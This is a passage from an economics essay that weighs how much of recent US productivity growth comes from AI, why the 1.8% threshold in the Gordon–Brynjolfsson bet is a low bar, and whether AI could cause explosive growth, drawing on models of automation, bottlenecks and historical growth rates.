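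Kelly Services says the bet was about whether AI would drive growth above 1.8%, which goes beyond the bet's terms. The digest includes nothing from Gordon about what caused the rise in productivity or whether he still ranks the Great Inventions above computers and AI. His concession does not commit him to a position on either question.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than it did in 2007–19. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that output per hour reflects many influences, including technology, investment, management and how fully firms use their capacity.

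Much of the productivity growth came before ChatGPT existed. Using data up to the third quarter of 2025, The Productivity Institute put growth at 2.0% a year since the end of 2019, but only 1.3% since the first quarter of 2021, so about half of the total gain came in the first five quarters. Restaurants and hotels, where output per hour is below average, laid off many workers in 2020, which raised the national average without making any individual worker more productive.

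This effect should have reversed as those businesses rehired, so comparing 2019 with 2026 is safer than starting or ending the comparison in the middle of the pandemic. Productivity did slip a little between early 2021 and late 2022. It then grew by 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, according to Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*.

That acceleration began within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Under the J-curve, firms that had just started to reorganise around generative AI should have seen measured productivity dip at that point. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain the rise has to credit older machine learning, as Rock does, or argue that generative AI needs much less reorganisation than electricity or computers did.

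The number of people using generative AI also limits how much of the rise in productivity it can explain. If the 13% of American workers who used AI daily at the end of 2025 each produced 10% more as a result, output per hour across the economy would be about 1.3% higher. By then, output per hour in nonfarm business was roughly 4% higher than it would have been at the 2007–19 pace. Occasional users would add something, and the 10% is only an assumption, but generative AI probably accounts for less than half of that extra growth. Its share could be larger in 2026, because the tools have improved and more people use them.

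Another way to look for AI's effect on productivity is to compare industries. EIG, a think tank that published Syverson's analysis, lists information, finance and professional services as the heaviest users of AI, and mining, construction, hotels and restaurants as the lightest. If AI is already raising productivity, growth should have picked up more in the first group. But even a clear difference could partly reflect the spread of remote work, which changed office industries more than building sites. The bureau's quarterly release shows that manufacturing productivity has grown by just 0.5% a year since the end of 2019, so most of the national growth must have come from other industries. AI could explain that pattern, but so could anything else that mainly affects services.

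AI may be raising output through spending on construction and equipment rather than through people using it. Bloom (2026), in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, puts investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. The technology news site The Decoder objects that spending on this scale, rather than gains from using AI, could be driving much of the GDP growth that Brynjolfsson cites.

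This objection is stronger against GDP figures than against productivity figures. Building a data centre adds to hours worked as well as output, so it raises average national productivity only if it produces more per hour than other work does. The finished equipment matters more, because extra capital raises output per hour even without innovation. The bet counts that gain in full, but total factor productivity would not.

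Weak hiring is another possibility. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, observes that the economy has kept expanding while job growth has slowed to a trickle. AI could be letting firms produce more with the staff they have. Firms nervous about the future could also be asking their staff to work harder, which would not last. But a lack of hiring may itself be holding productivity back, according to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026).

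Brynjolfsson reads the data more confidently. In a *Financial Times* column in February 2026, he wrote that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". That should mean faster growth, but growth was slower in 2025 than in 2024, and over the year to the third quarter of 2026 it was about the same as in 2025.

Brynjolfsson also has a financial interest in the question. McAfee discloses that he, Brynjolfsson and Rock co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. That is a reason to want evidence from people outside the company before crediting AI with the rise in productivity, though it doesn't affect the official figures or who wins the bet.

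### Why 1.8% is a low bar

Brynjolfsson can win the bet with growth far below the 2.8% a year of 1920–70, the pace in Gordon's historical argument. At that pace, output per hour quadrupled in 50 years. Growth of 2.2% would triple it in the same time, and growth of 1.8% would multiply it by only 2.4.

The 2.2% rate also covers only nonfarm business, which produced about 76% of American GDP in 2025, while Gordon's benchmark covers the whole economy. That includes government, where output is hard to measure and the statistics tend to show little productivity growth. If productivity in the other 24% did not grow at all, 2.2% growth in nonfarm business would amount to about 1.7% for the whole economy.

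That is close to the pace Gordon took as normal, since the growth rates in his 2012 paper average about 1.6% a year for 1972–2012. To win the bet, he needed the 2020s to be nearly as slow as the 2010s, which was a gloomier prediction than his account of the Great Inventions required. His loss is good evidence that he was wrong to treat the slow growth after 2004 as a guide to the next decade, but much weaker evidence that he was wrong about 1920–70.

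The internet boom shows how the bet differs from Gordon's claim about the great inventions. By EIG's figures, productivity grew by nearly 3.0% a year in 1995–2004, and earlier general-purpose technologies brought growth above 2.5% for a decade or longer. Brynjolfsson would have won easily if the bet had covered 1995–2004. Gordon counts those years as evidence for his view because the growth did not last.

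## Whether the argument counts against explosive growth

Gordon and Brynjolfsson bet on whether productivity growth would be above or below 1.8% a year. Some people who build AI expect the whole economy to grow many times faster than that, and Gordon's account of past growth is an obvious reason to doubt them.

Explosive growth usually means world output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times the normal rate. At that pace the world economy would double every two to three years, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also require output to be 30% above its previous peak, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count.

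An economic singularity is growth that keeps accelerating. In some models output becomes infinite on a particular date, which means the model stops applying before then. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus uses a more practical threshold, under which the singularity arrives when growth passes 20% a year.

### The range of forecasts

The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is near the bottom of the range. Bloom puts it at 0.5% of extra growth in total over a decade, while *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) puts it at about 0.1 percentage points a year. Bloom and his co-authors surveyed 6,000 business executives, who expected more. On average, they thought AI would add 2.25% to their sales over three years.

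Most of the high forecasts come from the AI industry. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10–15% a year (Bloom gives Amodei's range as 10–20%). Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in "Situational Awareness" that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

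Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich we will be in 15 years before picking a growth rate. The table shows how rich we would be under each forecast if the growth lasted 15 years, which not all the forecasters claim it will.

| Growth, % a year | Source of the figure | Size of the economy after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Acemoglu's 0.1 points on top of a 2% trend | 1.4 |
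| 4–5 | Moll and Imas's baseline | 1.8–2.1 |
| 7 | ARK Invest, an investment manager | 2.8 |
| 10–15 | Amodei | 4.2–8.1 |
| 20 | Epoch AI, a research group, if certain conditions hold | 15 |
| 30 | Aschenbrenner | 51 |
| 100 | Douglas | about 33,000 |

### How Gordon enters the debate

Nordhaus cites Gordon as a modern example of the view that growth is heading for stagnation, and introduces the singularity as "the opposite idea". One of his six tests for an approaching singularity is whether productivity growth is rising. In Gordon's data, which start in 1890, growth in total factor productivity rises to a peak in the 1950s and then falls, so Nordhaus marks the test as negative. Three of the other tests are negative or ambiguous. The remaining two are weakly positive, but they imply that the singularity is about a century or more away.

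Nordhaus takes the productivity record from Gordon but does not use his claim that plumbing mattered more than computers. The test is a weak guide to the future, because in Nordhaus's simulation of a singularity, growth goes "off the charts" only after about 70 years. An economy on that path could fail the test for decades.

Other sceptics make a similar argument without relying on Gordon. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) responds to a prediction of 20% growth by citing the economic historian Brad DeLong on the fifty years after 1870. Electricity and mass consumption produced "an entirely different world" in that time, yet measured growth was never extreme. Rinehart's *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (2026) notes that Britain's economy grew by 2.3% a year in the strongest years of the Industrial Revolution, about the same as the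 American economy in 2000–2025.

The argument against explosive growth is that even electricity and the internal combustion engine never pushed growth in the leading economies far above 2–3% a year for long, so AI will not either. Gordon's ranking of AI below these inventions strengthens the argument, because a lesser invention would have even less chance of raising growth that far.

The historical premise is right. Countries that were catching up have grown faster, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that China grew around 10% a year for a long time, but China could copy existing technology. Erdil and Besiroglu, who do not cite Gordon, also accept the inference for most technologies. They would not expect explosive growth from cheap fusion power, for instance. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may differ mainly in their starting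 beliefs. A century and a half of steady growth is a sensible place to start, and whether to move far from it depends on how different AI is from earlier technologies.

### Why AI could differ from electricity

Gordon compares products and their uses, for example a tap with a smartphone. Models of explosive growth depend on AI replacing workers and researchers. Both could be right, because AI might never give a household anything as valuable as running water, yet the economy could still grow explosively if AI made it possible to produce far more of everything.

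Economists call an input accumulable if people can get more of it by investing output. Machines and power stations are accumulable, but workers are not, because a country can't double its workforce by spending more on it. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the scarcity of labour has kept growth steady, and that AI able to do most or all jobs would end that scarcity. Electricity made each factory worker more productive, but factories still needed people to run them, so labour remained scarce.

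Nordhaus makes the same distinction with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot makes it infinite. Steam and electricity were like the first change, because they raised output per worker but still required workers.

This is a good reply to the historical argument, but only for AI that can take over most or all of the work. AI that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check still multiplies human work, so it is fair to compare it with electricity.

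### How output could feed on itself

Suppose AI can do every job, including research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's first model, output (Y) then depends on the level of technology (A) and the stock of machines (K), which includes the AI:

Y = A × K^β

If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Part of the output goes to more machines and part to research, which improves the technology. Ideas get harder to find, so research has diminishing returns. By the estimate Erdil and Besiroglu take from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, doubling research effort eventually improves technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25.

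Now double both the machines and the research. Output rises by a factor of

2 × 1.25 = 2.5

An economy with 2.5 times the output can invest more than twice as much, so the next round is bigger and arrives sooner. Growth accelerates as long as β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β must be above 0.68.

In an economy that still needs people, investment can double the machines but not the workers. With Gordon's typical value of one third for β, doubling machines and research raises output by a factor of only about 1.26 × 1.25, or 1.6. That isn't enough to double them again, so the process slows. Output also fed back into investment throughout the age of electricity, but the feedback was too weak to accelerate growth.

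Erdil and Besiroglu also have a version with no technological progress at all, in which the economy simply builds more digital workers. They estimate that computing hardware able to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then grow by 30% a year. The result is very sensitive to that cost. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast. (Hardware keeps getting cheaper, which helps, but the estimate leaves out robots, which doesn't.)

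They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. By their account, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy put the probability of explosive growth at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. These are judgements about models that nobody has been able to test in an economy where AI does nearly all work. The models do show that steady growth in the past, when labour was scarce, doesn't guarantee steady growth once labour is no longer scarce.

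### What one slow task can do

A bottleneck is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however fast other tasks improve. Nordhaus's pilotless aircraft, for example, still needs fuel, maintenance and somewhere to land. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They treat AI as the latest stage of automation, which has been going on for at least 200 years. In their models, growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything, because the remaining tasks take up a growing share of spending. The same can happen in research if experiments take as long as before.

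Take an economy with 100 workers, of whom 50 do office work and 50 do physical work. Each unit of output needs a fixed amount of both. AI then makes the office work free, and the 50 office workers move to physical jobs. There are now twice as many people doing physical work, so output doubles, and it can't rise any further. If the change takes 20 years, it adds

2^(1/20) − 1 ≈ 3.5% a year

and then stops. On top of ordinary growth of 2%, the total is about 5.6%, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but nowhere near explosive. Making the AI better at office work adds nothing. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* has a similar example, in which AI makes writing 100 times faster while construction stays the same, and the economy only doubles.

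The example makes several assumptions, some of which exaggerate AI's effect on output. It assumes that accountants can become plumbers and do the job as well as existing plumbers. If none of them could switch, output wouldn't rise at all, because the same 50 people would be doing the physical work. It also assumes that there are enough tools and materials for twice as many physical workers.

Other assumptions limit AI's estimated effect. One is that physical work gets no more productive, even though free engineering and planning would probably help it. Another is that the proportions of office and physical work are fixed, so nobody can use more office work to save on physical work, say by designing a building that takes fewer hours to put up. The speed also matters a great deal, because the same doubling over five years would add about 15% a year.

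Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula that relaxes the assumption of fixed proportions. If people still do a fraction f of the tasks, and AI does the rest at almost no cost, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). The parameter ρ is negative and measures how poorly tasks substitute for each other. Fixed proportions are the extreme case, where the factor is 1/f. With ρ = −1, within the range they consider plausible, the factor is 1/f².

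| Share of tasks people still do | Output with fixed proportions | Added growth over 20 years, % a year | Output with ρ = −1 | Added growth over 20 years, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5 | 4 times | 7.2 |
| 25% | 4 times | 7.2 | 16 times | 15 |
| 10% | 10 times | 12 | 100 times | 26 |
| 1% | 100 times | 26 | 10,000 times | 58 |

The choice of ρ explains a lot of the disagreement. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which growth passes 30% a year once AI does about 50–70% of tasks. The simulation's default value for ρ is −0.65. With that value, the formula above implies that automating half of all tasks would multiply output by almost six. The range Erdil and Besiroglu use comes from studies of how easily machines have replaced labour in the American economy. That range may not apply to an economy where one kind of work is nearly free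 and another is as expensive as ever.

Nordhaus found some evidence of bottlenecks in consumer spending. Across 89 categories since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, as one would expect if people cannot easily swap one kind of good for another. But the effect on growth was only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Bottlenecks are real, then, but this history is little guide to how much they would limit growth if half the economy's work became free.

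If AI and robots can do every task, f is zero and the ceiling disappears. Output then depends on how fast the economy can build machines, and the feedback described earlier drives growth. Land and energy would still limit output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people have built on only about 1–2% of the Earth's habitable land, and that energy use could grow roughly a thousandfold. If output kept needing as much land per unit as it does today, it could rise about a hundredfold before space ran out. At 30% growth a year, that would take less than 18 years, so these limits would not prevent explosive growth, though they would eventually end it.

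This makes the last few tasks unusually important. If tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, automating 90% of an economy's work can raise output at most tenfold, while automating all of it removes that limit.

### Great capabilities and 4–5% growth

Moll and Imas expect enormous progress in AI but still doubt the high growth forecasts. They call themselves "extremely bullish" and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they say it is not a forecast.

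They argue that double-digit growth needs five things to go right. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces rather than shift their money to things it can't make, such as personal care or scarce land. Somebody has to buy all the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Finally, AI has to automate research so that technology advances explosively.

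The first two objections are the strongest, and the second repeats the bottleneck argument. But Moll and Imas go too far in saying that all five have to hold. In Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, digital workers produce 30% growth without new technology if they are cheap enough, so automated research is one route to explosive growth but not a requirement.

Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. As with Gordon's wager, the threshold is a poor test of the argument, because they would still win the bet if growth were 12% a year, even though that would prove them wrong about double-digit growth.

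Their baseline also counts against Gordon's claim. If hours worked keep growing as slowly as they have since 2019, economic growth of 4–5% means productivity growth of roughly 4%, well above the 2.8% of 1920–70, the best half-century on Gordon's record. Sceptics of explosive growth can therefore still expect AI to raise productivity faster than it rose in that period.

### Is the Industrial Revolution a precedent?

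People who expect explosive growth also have a historical argument. British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, about 15 times as fast. Anyone who had called that acceleration impossible in 1700 would have been wrong, so a tenfold acceleration today may be possible too.

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks this comparison is misleading. Ten times an average of 0.07% is only 0.7%, and years with growth that high were fairly common before the Industrial Revolution made that pace normal. Explosive growth at ten times today's average would be around 20%, a pace that leading economies hardly ever reach.

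Clancy then measures the acceleration against the usual year-to-year variation in growth. By that standard, an acceleration of the same size today would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year. This usefully corrects the claim that growth has already jumped 15-fold and could easily do so again, but it is less convincing as an estimate of what AI could do. Much of the yearly variation in a farming economy came from the weather, which has no obvious bearing on how far automation can raise growth.

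*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, interprets the same history differently. It argues that growth took off because new technology let people substitute other inputs for land, which had been the main limit on production. AI could do the same for labour. If that is right, the size of the earlier jump matters less than whether AI removes the current limit on growth. The essay concedes that current data give little indication of how close that is.

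Gordon's account of history is hard to reconcile with any argument that growth of about 2% is a law of nature. He uses the rise and fall of growth to warn that rapid growth can end, but the same record shows that new technology can speed growth up.

Gordon's record also shows that productivity growth has changed only modestly. Output per hour grew about one percentage point faster in 1920–70 than in the half-century before. That is a reasonable guide to AI as long as people remain essential to most production, but the record includes no period in which they were not.
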